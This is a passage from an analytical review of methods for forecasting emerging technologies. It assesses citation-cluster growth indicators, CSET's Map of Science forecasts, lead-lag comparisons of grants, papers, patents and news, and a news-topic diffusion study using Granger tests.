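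The study uses graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, to show how research communities respond to a discovery. When a scalable way to make graphene appeared in 2004, communities already working on graphite could take it up quickly. Researchers from related areas such as carbon nanotubes joined them, and new communities formed later around applications such as batteries. A forecast based on existing communities can therefore detect a new technology if one of those communities takes it up, though that community may have an unfamiliar name.

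### What counts as exceptional growth

Klavans and colleagues calculated the growth of a community's share of all papers, *S*, as

$$G = \left(\frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{peak}}}\right)^{1/(\text{target year} - \text{peak year})}$$

where the target year is three years after the forecast, and the peak year is when the community's share was highest, up to the date of the forecast. Growth is exceptional if G exceeds 1.08, or 8% a year. They took this from a tradition in business of treating 10% revenue growth as the mark of a promising market. Because the number of papers was growing by about 2% a year, 8% growth in share means roughly 10% growth in papers.

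For a community at its peak, this means a 26% rise in share over three years. The requirement is much stricter for communities past their peak, because growth counts from the peak. A community that peaked five years ago must end the three years 85% above its old peak. If its share has halved since then and doubles in those three years, it only returns to its old peak, so its growth counts as zero. This rule keeps a rebound after a temporary dip from looking like the start of a boom. But it also excludes most revivals, so a community's distance from its peak predicts the outcome partly by definition.

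### The four indicators

Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators, of which four measured a community's stage of life, three its academic importance and three its size. They used probit regression, which resembles the logistic regression in the 2016 study of topic roles. They added indicators one at a time and stopped at four, when adding another improved the fit too little to be worthwhile.

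| Indicator | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | How recent the community's papers from the last ten years are | 0.473 |
| Stage | How recently the community reached its peak share | 0.292 |
| Top journals | Number of papers in the 250 highest-ranked journals that year | 0.113 |
| Change in reference vitality | Whether papers cite newer work than the community usually does | 0.100 |

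Stage is 1 / (1 + years since the peak), so a community at its peak gets 1 and one that peaked three years ago gets 0.25. Paper vitality is the average of the same kind of fraction, calculated from each paper's age. Each indicator is then expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below the average community.

In 2014, the community with the highest score in computing was software-defined networks, in which software controls the routing of data. Its score was

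$$0.473 \times 5.03 + 0.292 \times 3.47 + 0.113 \times 3.12 + 0.100 \times 0.54 \approx 3.80$$

Its share then grew by 45.9% a year. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing communities that year later grew exceptionally, including the internet of things (54.8% a year) and wireless charging for electric vehicles (20.2%). The other two were research on monitoring household appliances' electricity use, which grew by 4.4% a year, and research on the energy efficiency of mobile networks, which shrank slightly. As in the earlier studies, these figures measure published papers rather than use of the technologies.

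### Results by field

For each test, Klavans and colleagues ranked the communities by score and flagged the top ones, choosing 1.5 times as many as later had exceptional growth. Recall is therefore always 1.5 times precision, so a test meets both parts of the FUSE standard or neither. This also gives the method a slight advantage, because a forecaster in 2014 would not have known how many communities would grow exceptionally.

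Across all communities, neither map reached a CSI of 25% in any year. Among communities with at least 20 papers in the forecast year, the second map reached 25% every year, and the first did so every year except 2010, 2011 and 2012.

Leaving out the small communities makes statistical sense, since one with five papers needs only seven to count as growing exceptionally. Klavans and colleagues add that users don't care about communities that small. But about two thirds of the communities in the 2013 and 2014 data fell below the size limit, and a new technology is likely to start in one of them. The successful forecasts are about which established communities will keep expanding, which is less than most people would want from an early indicator.

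The results of forecasts made from 2014 data, excluding the small communities, differ by field. Precision must be at least 33.3% to meet the standard. The table's patent column shows how often US patents cited the average paper in the field.

| Field | Patent citations per paper | Grew exceptionally (first map) | Precision, first map | Precision, second map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 0.147 | 3.6% | 42.1% | 37.5% |
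| Computing | 0.143 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| Applied physics | 0.125 | 5.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Medicine | 0.099 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 39.8% |
| Infectious disease | 0.077 | 2.2% | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| Engineering | 0.034 | 5.6% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Sustainability | 0.032 | 3.7% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| Basic physics | 0.027 | 1.1% | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Civics | 0.015 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 30.1% |

On each map, six of the nine fields met the standard, and five fields met it on both. Basic physics passed on the first map with five correct flags out of 14, and would have failed with one fewer. Civics, which covers subjects such as law, economics and political science, failed on both. Klavans and colleagues suggest that popular media and the internet might give better early signs of growth in that field.

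Whether a field passes also depends on how common exceptional growth is in it. In engineering, the flagged communities were about six times as likely to grow exceptionally as the average community, and the field passed. In sustainability, they were about eight times as likely, but the field failed because exceptional growth was rarer there.

The forecasts worked best in the four fields whose papers are cited most by patents. Klavans and colleagues find this intriguing but don't claim that one causes the other. The comparison is between nine broad fields, and it doesn't show that the flagged communities within them led to more patents or products than other communities did.

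### How much of this is momentum?

Both indicators with large weights describe past growth. A community is at its peak share because it has been growing, and its papers are mostly recent for the same reason. In the example of software-defined networks, these two indicators contributed 3.39 of the 3.80 points. Klavans and colleagues acknowledge that the most obvious indicators, those based on publication trends, worked best.

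The study didn't compare the method with a momentum baseline, but one of its tables allows a rough comparison. It shows how many communities with at least 20 papers went on to exceptional growth, grouped by how long ago they had peaked.

| Years since peak | Communities, 2013 (first map) | Grew exceptionally | Communities, 2015 (second map) | Grew exceptionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,397 | 17.9% | 4,585 | 22.9% |
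| 1 | 2,379 | 6.7% | 2,155 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1,814 | 1.6% | 1,558 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1,555 | 0.6% | 1,354 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1,464 | 0.4% | 1,258 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1,543 | 0.1% | 1,260 | 0.1% |
| More than 5 | 13,150 | 0.03% | 10,730 | 0.04% |

The simplest momentum rule, which needs no statistics, is to flag every community at its peak. In 2013 this would have flagged 5,397 communities and found 967 of the 1,177 that surged, for a recall of 82%, a precision of 18% and a CSI of 17%. On the second map in 2015, the CSI would have been 22%. The full method's 2014 results, combined across fields, give a CSI of about 27% on the first map and 30% on the second. The comparison is approximate because the years differ by one, but the full method seems to gain eight to ten percentage points over the simple rule.

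Even that probably overstates the advantage over momentum. The simple rule flags more than four times as many communities as surged in 2013, and every false alarm lowers its CSI. A better baseline would rank the communities at their peak by recent growth and flag only the fastest, and it might score much closer to the method. The method could add quite little to a good momentum forecast.

### Which forecasts were free of later information?

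A clustering program that uses citations places a paper partly by which later papers cite it, so forecasts tested on past years use information that wasn't available at the time. On the second map, the program placed papers from 2010 using 69 million references and 39 million later citations. All the scored forecasts on that map have this problem because they come from years before 2018. Klavans and colleagues consider it mild because they estimate that new citations would move less than 1% of papers to another community each year, but they didn't measure its effect on the forecasts.

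The first map offers a better test. Its communities came from papers up to 2012, and Klavans and colleagues placed later papers by their references alone, so they treat the forecasts from 2013 and 2014 as free of later information. But they also fitted the weights on those two years, using outcomes up to 2017 that no forecaster could have had at the time. These forecasts are therefore not an independent test of the weights, and most of the forecasts from other years were not free of later information.

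Fitting the weights probably caused little overfitting, because the model had only four weights and 161,660 cases. When Klavans and colleagues refitted it on other years and on the second map, paper vitality always ranked first and stage second. They concede, though, that they chose these indicators partly because they had worked on the first map.

The 2012 forecast avoids both problems, because it used no later citations and 2012 was not among the years used for fitting. It missed the standard, as did the forecasts from 2010 and 2011. Klavans and colleagues can't explain the dip, but suspect either the way they added later papers or flaws in the older clustering program. The timing favours the first explanation, because these are the only three years in which the forecast falls in the original part of the map and the outcome falls in the added part. Growth measured across that join may be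 unreliable, so the 2012 result isn't a fair test either.

### The forecasts in the Map of Science

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, ran a more independent test of the method on a different collection of papers. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, combined four databases, including a large Chinese one, and divided 104.9 million papers into 126,915 clusters. They kept the four weights from 2020 but swapped the indicator that had the smallest weight for a measure of how recent the citations to a cluster's papers were.

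Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the forecasts on three past periods, 2014–2017, 2015–2018 and 2016–2019, and built nine maps for each, changing only the random starting point. The average CSI was 0.17, well below 0.25, ranging only from 0.16 to 0.19. For clusters about AI, the average was 0.19, but the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because each run of the clustering program produced different AI clusters. They attribute the lower scores to the combined data, which have fewer citation links per paper and therefore less distinct clusters. The weights may also work best on the database and years they came from.

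CSET built the forecast into its Map of Science, a free online tool for exploring research clusters. In an early comparison by CSET, 50,076 clusters had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, while the model forecast extreme growth for only 4,187. So many clusters had already grown quickly that past growth needs some kind of ranking before it can serve as a warning.

The forecasts did poorly in use. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs the Map, reports in *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* that the four-indicator model had a precision of about 10%. In ETO's newer data, just under 9% of clusters had extreme growth. If the share was similar when the old model was running, the model did hardly better than picking clusters at random.

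ETO has since replaced the old model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its age, its publication history, its mix of preprints and reviews, and the number of countries that collaborate in it. ETO trained the network on forecasts dated 2015 to 2022, whose outcomes are now known. Because extreme growth is rare, ETO repeated the examples of it in the training data so that the network couldn't do well by always predicting "no". ETO describes the improvement as "huge gains in predictive power".

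ETO measured that improvement by training the network on 80% of the clusters and testing it on the other 20%, with the same eight forecast years in both groups. This is better than the random split that Yu and colleagues used, which put the same concepts in both groups. But the network had already learned what growing clusters looked like in the years on which ETO tested it, including the pandemic, when publishing patterns were unusual. A forecaster has no such examples from the years ahead. ETO could instead train the network on forecasts from 2015 to 2018, whose outcomes were known by the end of 2021, and test it on forecasts from 2021 and 2022, but it describes no such test.

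The clusters may also contain later information. According to ETO's *Documentation*, ETO last redrew them in 2025, using citations and the similarity of titles and abstracts. It also merged any cluster with fewer than 50 articles into its neighbours. If the training data use these clusters, as seems likely, the boundaries of a cluster in the 2015 data depend partly on what researchers wrote and cited over the following decade. A line of research that looked promising in 2015 but never reached 50 articles would not appear as a cluster. This is a milder form of the bias in a hand-picked list of topics.

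The current forecasts avoid these problems because nobody knows the outcomes yet. With the July 2026 data update, the network uses publications up to the end of 2025 to forecast growth from 2026 to 2028. The clusters it flags include one on AI models that combine vision and language to control robots, and another on AI agents in space exploration. Researchers can properly test these forecasts once the 2028 figures are available.

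Scoring such a forecast assumes that the community still exists three years later. Murdick and Klavans describe a 2018 community working on image editing with generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two neural networks compete. By 2021 it had split into groups working on subjects such as video compression and biometric security. They now treat such splits as a signal, and have moved from forecasting exceptional growth to forecasting citations per paper. They also tested whether their equations carry over between periods, and found that equations fitted to the 2021 map explained 60% of the variation in citations on the 2018 map, compared with 67% for equations fitted to the 2018 map itself. This is encouraging, but the test applied later equations to earlier data, whereas a forecaster has to apply earlier equations to later data.

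CSET has also tried using the Map to help experts anticipate applications. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) selected 17 clusters and showed the list to six specialists in military AI. They selected clusters by measures such as how often other clusters cited them, but didn't use the extreme growth forecast, although it was available. The specialists found some of the clusters new and useful, including one on detecting forged images, but they noticed that large language models were missing, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this partly to their selection criteria and partly to the delay between a discovery and the papers about it.

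## Whether topics appear in grants and papers before patents and news

Most of the forecasts described so far used papers to predict later papers. Papers can give early warning of adoption only if they tend to precede it. The usual assumption is that funding comes first, followed by papers, patents, news, and then widespread use. Researchers have tested parts of this order by tracking the same topics in two or more collections and estimating the lag, the number of years by which one collection's trend follows another's. Testing the last step, from news to widespread use, requires records of use, such as the job advertisements that some researchers have compared with patents.

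### Grants and papers in computer science

In *Who Leads Whom*, Shi, Nallapati and colleagues (2010) asked whether topics appear in grants before papers. They collected about 17,000 grant abstracts from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of research, and about 471,000 abstracts of computer science papers, mostly from 1991 to 2008. They fitted one LDA model with 150 topics to both collections, then calculated each topic's share of the grants and of the papers in each year.

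A topic may take up 3% of grants and only 1% of papers, so they standardised each trend line by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This leaves only the line's shape. They then slid the paper line backward and forward in time and chose the shift τ that gave the largest value of

$$\sum_{y} \hat l_{\text{papers}}(y+\tau)\;\hat l_{\text{grants}}(y)$$

where $\hat l(y)$ is the standardised share in year *y*. The sum is large when the shifted lines are high in the same years and low in the same years. If a topic peaked among grants in 1997 and among papers in 1999, the best shift would probably be two years, with grants in the lead.

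Grants led papers in 67 of the 150 topics (45%), papers led grants in 49 (33%), and neither led in 34 (23%). Shi and colleagues don't give an average lag. In their examples, grants led by three years on neural networks. Papers led by two years on security and cryptography, and by three years on human-computer interaction. Mobile networks and data structures had no lag.

The 67 to 49 split is weak support for the idea that funding comes first. If either source were equally likely to lead in each of the 116 topics with a leader, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in nine. Grant abstracts also describe planned research, so one would expect them to appear a few years before the resulting papers. It is more surprising that papers led in a third of the topics.

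The lags for individual topics are also uncertain. The three counts add up to 150, so Shi and colleagues assigned a result to every topic, even though some, such as postdoctoral fellowships, occurred only in grants. Research on kernel machines, a machine learning method, was growing in papers while shrinking in grants, yet the formula still returns a best shift for it. If a topic grows steadily in two sources, the method would report no lag even if one runs two years behind the other, because two straight lines look identical after standardisation. The lags stayed the same when Shi and colleagues changed the number of topics, but this doesn't rule out either problem.

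The same approach also gave mixed results in economics. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) compared topic shares with citation counts from 1970 to 2018 for topics associated with Nobel Prizes. For several topics, the two series matched best with little or no lag. For others, one series clearly led the other, and one finance topic correlated negatively with its citations.

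### Estimating lags from words

*LeadLag LDA* (Nallapati and colleagues, 2011) estimates the lags within the topic model itself instead of comparing finished trend lines. It assumes that new ideas spread through new words or new emphasis on old ones. If grant abstracts start using a topic's new vocabulary before papers do, grants lead on that topic.

Nallapati and colleagues first tested this assumption with a simpler method, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Topical Lead-Lag across Corpora*, describe and extend. For each document in one collection, the program finds the most similar documents in the other, giving extra weight to distinctive words. It then averages the differences in date, weighted by similarity. Suppose a grant abstract from 2002 resembles papers from 2001, 2004 and 2006, with similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its lead is

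$$\frac{0.2\times(-1) + 0.3\times 2 + 0.5\times 4}{0.2+0.3+0.5} = 2.4 \text{ years}$$

The simple method recovered the accepted order between conference papers and journal articles in computing. Nallapati and colleagues then used its results to check the topic model, so the evidence for LeadLag LDA depends only indirectly on a known order. The simple method can also make growth look like a lead. If the number of papers rises every year, a grant abstract from the middle of the period has more papers to match after it than before it, so grants will look early even when neither source leads.

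Liu and colleagues tested their version against the judgement of two experts, who labelled pairs of grants and papers in visualisation and data mining. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 for visualisation and 0.84 for data mining, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for the simple method. But many of the papers came from the grants' own web pages, and their version gave extra weight to pairs with a shared author. The test shows that the program can match related documents, which is easier than estimating a whole topic's lag.

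A comparison of 1,968 NSF grants with 10,125 papers from 2000 to 2009 found that the lead switched between grants and papers at least once in most of the visualisation topics examined. In visual analytics, papers led from 2006 and grants led after 2008. A founder of the field explained that the Department of Homeland Security had been its main funder in the early years and that the NSF started a programme in 2008. Papers therefore led NSF grants at first but probably didn't lead funding overall, because the early money came from an agency whose grants weren't included.

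### How dates and wording can create a lag

A lag may also come from how each source records events. Suppose a university group and a company make the same invention in January 2011 (the dates in this example are invented).

| Record | Date |
|---|---|
| The company files a patent application | January 2011 |
| The university group posts a preprint | January 2011 |
| A journal publishes the group's paper | January 2012 |
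| The patent office publishes the application | July 2012 |
| The patent office grants the patent | January 2014 |

Whether papers appear before patents depends on which dates a study compares. Even if the work behind a paper and a patent happened at the same time, a study that uses preprints and published applications will find that papers lead by 18 months. If it uses journal articles instead, patents lead by a year when measured by filing date, and papers lead by two years when patents are measured by grant date.

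Disclosure rules can also affect the order. In most countries, inventors can't patent something they have already published, so those who want both a patent and a paper apply for the patent first. This may be why Ofer and colleagues found that the yearly number of CRISPR papers correlated slightly better with patents filed the year before (0.98) than with patents filed the same year (0.93).

Differences in wording can add several more years to the measured lag. If patent lawyers write "semiconductor light-emitting device" until 2015 and then switch to "blue LED", a search for "blue LED" will date the patents to 2015, even if the inventors were working on the technology earlier. Fitting one topic model to both sources helps if the documents share enough other words. But Shi and colleagues had about 28 papers for every grant, so their topics mostly reflect the vocabulary of papers. LeadLag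 LDA is more prone to errors from wording because it assumes an idea arrives late when the word for it does.

### From science to patents to news

In 1997, Watts and Porter proposed tracking a technology through its life with a sequence of indicators: basic research papers, engineering papers, patents and then newspaper articles. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) cites an earlier comparison that gives some support for this order, with trends appearing in papers on average four to five years before patents and nine years before web searches and news.

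Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested the sequence on three technologies, including laser cladding, a process for coating metal surfaces. They recorded the first year each technology's name appeared in a title or headline in each of four databases, without using a topic model.

| | Laser cladding | Biodiesel | Blue LED |
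|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research papers | 1980 | 1992 | 1975 |
| Engineering papers | 1981 | 1992 | 1976 |
| US patents | 1993 | 1995 | 1988 |
| English-language news | 2006 | 1992 | 1983 |

The order held only for laser cladding. Biodiesel appeared in the news in the same year as in the research databases and three years before patents. Blue LEDs appeared in the news five years before patents. Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that the order fits technologies that come out of science, as laser cladding did. Biodiesel relied on conventional technology and had political and farming interests behind it, while demand for blue LEDs existed before scientists could make good ones. These explanations are plausible, but Järvenpää and colleagues gave a separate one for each technology after seeing the results. They concede that the order can be known only afterwards, which makes it of little use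 for forecasting.

Titles are also a poor guide to when patenting began. Järvenpää and colleagues found 11 US patents with "laser cladding" in the title, while an earlier study that searched more than titles and included European and Japanese databases found 580. An earlier blue LED patent under another name could restore the expected order. However, the news archives have limited coverage of the 1970s and 1980s, so the first blue LED story may have appeared before 1983, which would move the results further from the expected order. The 1992 date for biodiesel may mostly reflect when the name caught on, since engineers had run diesel engines on vegetable oil long before.

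Even when a topic appears in research before news, that order may be little evidence of the technology's use. Blue LEDs appeared in research titles in 1975 and in headlines in 1983, but the improved device that made them popular dates from 1993.

### A larger test with papers and patents

Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2020), in *ResearchFlow*, repeated the comparison for 5,000 computer science topics, using 3.5 million papers and 2 million patents from 1990 to 2018. They separated documents by universities from those by companies. To determine the order, they compared the years in which each topic reached ten documents in each source. They also found the time shift that best matched the trend lines, much as Shi and colleagues did, but counted only topics with a correlation of at least 0.7 after the shift.

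| Comparison | First to ten documents | Best match of trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| University papers and company papers | Universities by 5.6 years | Companies by 1.8 years |
| University papers and company patents | Papers by 6.7 years | Papers by 1.0 year |
| Company papers and company patents | Papers by 1.0 year | Papers by 2.6 years |

Papers came before company patents on both measures, but whether universities or companies came first depended on the measure. Salatino and colleagues think both results are real, because universities usually start work on a topic first, but a surge of interest in industry, as with social media, then sets off a surge of university papers. The summary of another version of the study, which used 7 million papers, gave only the industry lead of about two years.

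Much of the universities' 5.6-year lead probably arises because they published 4.3 times as many of the papers as companies did. If a topic makes up the same share of both groups' papers and its count doubles every two years, it will reach ten company papers about four years after it reaches ten university papers. The effect of collection size is clearer in patents. Universities had only 46,000, and topics reached ten university patents an average of 13.7 years after reaching ten company patents. When Salatino and colleagues matched the trend lines, the gap between the two was 0.4 years.

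Collection size matters less for the 6.7-year gap between university papers and company patents, because those collections are closer in size. But the gap varies greatly between topics, with a standard deviation of 7.4 years. Differences in wording may also account for part of the gap, because the list of topics came from papers. A program generated the list from 16 million publications, mostly in computer science (Salatino, Mannocci and Osborne, 2021, *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs*).

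The 1.8-year industry lead in the trend-line results describes only a small minority of topics, the 327 that passed the correlation test for university and company papers. The search also allowed shifts that left only two years of overlap, and over two years almost any two lines correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively. Salatino and colleagues noticed that several shifts could fit about equally well, and chose among them by how close together the lines were.

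Citations link patents to papers without matching vocabulary, and they suggest longer gaps between the two. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) puts the average gap between a patent and the human-computer interaction papers it cites at about 10.5 years. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) reports that it takes more than eight years on average for a patent to cite a responsible AI paper, and attributes part of the delay to patents being published more slowly. These figures measure the age of the research that patents cite, so companies may have been working on the same topics for years before the patents appeared.

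*Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (Bin Ramli, 2026) reports the reverse order, with patents ahead of papers. Bin Ramli sorted 20,000 AI preprints and 10,000 US patents into eight topics and looked for the time lag that best aligned their quarterly counts. Patents led in all eight topics, by between 2.5 and 8 years, with a lead of 4.5 years for large language models.

These leads are probably artefacts. Bin Ramli used raw counts and dated patents by filing date, with a cut-off at 2025. Bin Ramli says applications take 18 to 36 months to reach public databases, so many of the latest filings would be missing. The preprints run into 2026 and surge that year, which Bin Ramli attributes to updates in the index. The patent counts therefore peak too early and the preprint counts too late. Shifting one series by eight years also leaves less than three years of overlapping data. Bin Ramli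 presents the offsets as specific to this sample.

### Do papers improve forecasts of patents?

Even if patents reliably follow papers, that wouldn't show that papers improve a forecast of patents, since earlier patents might already contain the same information. A Granger test checks whether one series improves forecasts of another beyond what the other's own past provides. Salatino and colleagues made a similar comparison with a neural network. They took five-year periods in which a topic had fewer than ten patents and predicted whether companies would produce more than 50 patents on it over the next ten years.

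| Data given to the network | F1 |
|---|---|
| University papers | 64.6% |
| Company patents | 75.2% |
| Company papers | 76.9% |
| University papers and company patents | 79.5% |
| Company papers and company patents | 81.4% |
| All papers and patents, in four separate series | 84.6% |

Adding university papers to company patents raised the score by 4.3 points, and adding company papers raised it by 6.2. This is better evidence than any of the lags that papers are an early indicator, because the comparison includes the patents' own history. University papers alone scored lowest of the options in the table, below the 67% that always answering "yes" would score if half the cases were positive.

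The scores probably overstate how well the network would do in a real forecast. Salatino and colleagues divided the 9,776 cases into ten parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other nine. As with Yu and colleagues' random split, this apparently let the network train on the same topics it was tested on, even in overlapping periods. All versions of the network had this advantage, but having more data on each topic may have made it easier to recognise topics from the training set, so part of the gain from adding papers could come from this overlap.

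## Reading technology news as a measure of diffusion

News comes out almost at once and reaches many potential buyers, whereas patents can take years to reach the public. In *Measuring the diffusion of innovations with paragraph vector topic models*, Lenz and Winker (2020) used technology news to measure diffusion, the spread of an innovation through a population. They fitted a topic model to 174,532 articles published from 1997 to 2016 on the news site of Heise, a German IT publisher. They treated the rise and fall of a topic's share as a measure of how far the technology had spread, then tested whether the shares helped predict Google searches.

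### From news articles to a diffusion curve

Their model, like BERTopic, turns each article into a vector and looks for clusters of vectors, but it learns the vectors from the corpus alone, without a pretrained language model. It does this with a method called Paragraph Vector, which starts by giving each article a vector of 100 random numbers. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict which words the article contains. For each real word, the program also draws five words at random, then adjusts the numbers to make the real word more probable and the random ones less so. After ten passes through the corpus, articles with similar vocabulary have similar vectors.

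Lenz and Winker then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which treats each topic as a bell-shaped cloud of points in the 100-dimensional space. Article *d* belongs to topic *i* with probability

$$p(i \mid d) = \frac{w_i\, g_i(d)}{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(d)}$$

where $g_i(d)$ is the density of cloud *i* at the article's position and $w_i$ is the cloud's share of the whole corpus. Suppose the clouds for tablets and smartphones have equal shares, and the tablet cloud is three times as dense at the position of some article. If no other cloud comes near, the article counts 75% toward tablets and 25% toward smartphones, whereas BERTopic would assign it wholly to one of them.

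Lenz and Winker chose the number of topics by comparing mixtures of 50 to 1,000 clouds on a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The best mixture had 675 clouds. They calculated a topic's monthly share by averaging its probabilities over that month's articles, as Hall and colleagues did for yearly shares of papers.

Heise published about 727 articles a month on average, so a typical topic received little more than one article's worth of weight each month. Such small numbers produce jagged lines, so Lenz and Winker smoothed their charts with a 12-month moving average that gives recent months more weight. Unlike a centred average, this uses no data from later months, but it makes peaks appear later than they occurred.

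### Tablets, Wikipedia and virtual reality

Lenz and Winker compared the lines with the standard hump-shaped diffusion curve, which shows how many people adopt an innovation in each period. The S-shaped curve of adoption shows the total number of adopters so far. In the earlier example of an S-curve, the gains between readings were 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points, which form such a hump. If news coverage follows this hump, it peaks when half of the eventual users have the technology, and once it has fallen most of the way back, nearly all of them do.

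The tablet topic, whose leading words included "androidtablet" and "zoll" (inch), began to rise around 2006 or 2007, peaked between 2010 and 2012, and then fell steeply. Lenz and Winker took the fall as a sign of successful diffusion and concluded that tablet adoption was almost complete. The Wikipedia topic rose faster, from 2002 to a peak around 2006, and they concluded that Wikipedia's diffusion was also almost complete. They suggest that how steeply a topic rises could measure how disruptive an innovation is.

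The virtual reality topic, whose leading words included the headset names "oculus", "rift" and "vive", had not peaked by the end of 2016. Its trend line looked like a bell curve nearing its top, so the researchers expected coverage to peak in 2018 or 2019 and then decline.

The supplement charts three more topics: the Kindle e-reader, the short-range radio standard NFC, and Tegra, a family of Nvidia chips that many Android tablets used. An article about a tablet with a Tegra chip could count toward either the Tegra topic or the tablet topic, so the tablet line may miss some coverage of tablets. It may also include articles about other devices, because it began to rise more than two years before Apple introduced the iPad in January 2010, and journalists also give laptop screen sizes in inches.

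### The Granger test

Lenz and Winker also looked for evidence beyond the shape of the lines, using monthly Google Trends figures for Germany from January 2004 to December 2016. Google Trends tracks how often people search for a term. It sets each term's busiest month to 100 and scales the other months to match, so the index shows how interest in tablets changed, but not whether more people searched for tablets than for Wikipedia.

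They then used a Granger test to check whether past news coverage improves a forecast of searches that already uses past searches. Suppose forecasts of next month's searches miss by 5 points on average when they use past searches alone, and by 4 points when they also use past news coverage. Adding even a useless series tends to improve the fit a little. The p-value is the probability that a useless series would improve it at least as much as news coverage did.

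The forecast with both series is

$$\Delta s_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i\, \Delta s_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{L} b_i\, \Delta n_{t-i} + e_t$$

where Δ*s* is the monthly change in searches, Δ*n* is the monthly change in the topic's share of the news, *L* is the number of past months in the forecast, and *e* is the error. If news coverage adds nothing, every *b* is zero. Swapping *s* and *n* tests whether searches help to predict the news. Since searches' own past is in both forecasts, the test has a kind of momentum baseline built in, which most of the studies of research topics lacked.

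Lenz and Winker used monthly changes because both series drift up and down for years, and two unrelated series that happen to drift together can seem to predict each other. They got similar results from versions of the test that allow for a long-run link between the two series.

| Topic | Past months used | News predicts searches | Searches predict news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 13 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.752 |
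| Wikipedia | 2 | p = 0.062 | p = 0.214 |
| Virtual reality | 5 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.001 |

Tablets are the only topic for which news coverage clearly predicts later searches but not the reverse. For Wikipedia, a series with no predictive value would do as well about 6% of the time, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The search data also begin in 2004, halfway through the Wikipedia topic's rise.

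For virtual reality, news coverage and searches each help to predict the other. The last p-value in the table may be a misprint, because the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.009, but that is still strong evidence. Lenz and Winker conclude from the table that news topics help to predict searches. For virtual reality, the table also supports prediction from searches to news, so the result is feedback. Journalists may write more about what people are already looking up, or launches of new headsets may set off both articles and searches.

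Lenz and Winker suggest that journalists notice new ideas sooner than consumers do, and that consumers read about a technology and then search for it. The tablet result fits this account, but one series can help predict another without causing it. Manufacturers often show a device to the press months before it goes on sale. Articles would then appear before searches, even if nobody who searched had read the articles.

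Seasonal patterns could also make news coverage appear to lead searches. The tablet forecast used 13 months of past changes, and Lenz and Winker mention no seasonal adjustment. If articles about tablets peak around trade fairs every year and searches peak around Christmas, coverage could help to predict searches without being an early sign of adoption. The past searches in the forecast would capture some of this pattern, but perhaps not all of it.

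The p-values also don't show how useful the lead is. Lenz and Winker don't report how much smaller the forecast errors became, and they fitted and tested the equations on the same months. The lead is short, because the forecasts look back 13 months at most, so the test can't show whether a peak in coverage comes years before a peak in use.

### Three topics out of 675

Lenz and Winker present the three topics as examples, one each of a product, a process and a technology innovation. The comparison also works only for topics with a short name that people would type into Google. All three were famous by 2016, and the main text has no example of a technology that journalists covered heavily and consumers ignored. If Lenz and Winker had tested all 675 topics at the 10% significance level, which the Wikipedia topic passed, about 67 would have passed by chance. The tablet result is too strong to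 dismiss as chance, but it can't show how often news leads searches.

They acknowledge that the model has a "forward looking bias", because they fitted it once to all 20 years. Nobody had written about the Oculus Rift in 2010, so a model fitted that year could not have had a topic with "oculus" and "rift" among its leading words. They also used later articles to choose the vocabulary. They dropped every word that appeared in fewer than 0.05% of the articles (about 87), because very rare words otherwise turned up among a topic's leading words. A new product's name would often fall below that limit in its first months.

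Researchers could remove this bias more easily than BERTopic's, because Paragraph Vector learns only from the corpus. They could refit the model at each date to the articles available by then. Lenz and Winker name this refitting as a future extension.

Searches also measure attention, not adoption. Lenz and Winker cite earlier research which found that searches for a product change well before purchases do, and this suggests a chain from news to searches to sales. But even if both links hold, news might add nothing to a sales forecast that already includes searches. Lenz and Winker concede that a technology people discuss but don't adopt is not an innovation, and they leave the question of success to later research.

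They compare the topic with actual participation only once, in the supplement, where they chart the Wikipedia topic against the number of new Wikipedia contributors in Germany each month. They write that the chart generally supports the topic as a measure of diffusion, but give no correlation or test. New contributors are a reasonable match for a hump-shaped curve because they are counted as they arrive, not as a running total. But far more people read Wikipedia than write for it, and the number of new contributors could peak while readership was still growing.

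### Tablets after the coverage fell

Tablets allow a better check, because German trade bodies tracked sales and the statistical office surveyed households. The German digital industry association Bitkom's *Consumer Electronics 2014* (2014) reports sales of 0.7 million tablets in 2010, 2.0 million in 2011, 5.3 million in 2012 and 8.0 million in 2013. Germans bought about as many tablets in 2013, when coverage was already falling, as in its three peak years, 2010 to 2012, combined. According to the data company Statista, sales to private consumers peaked in 2014 at 6.64 million.

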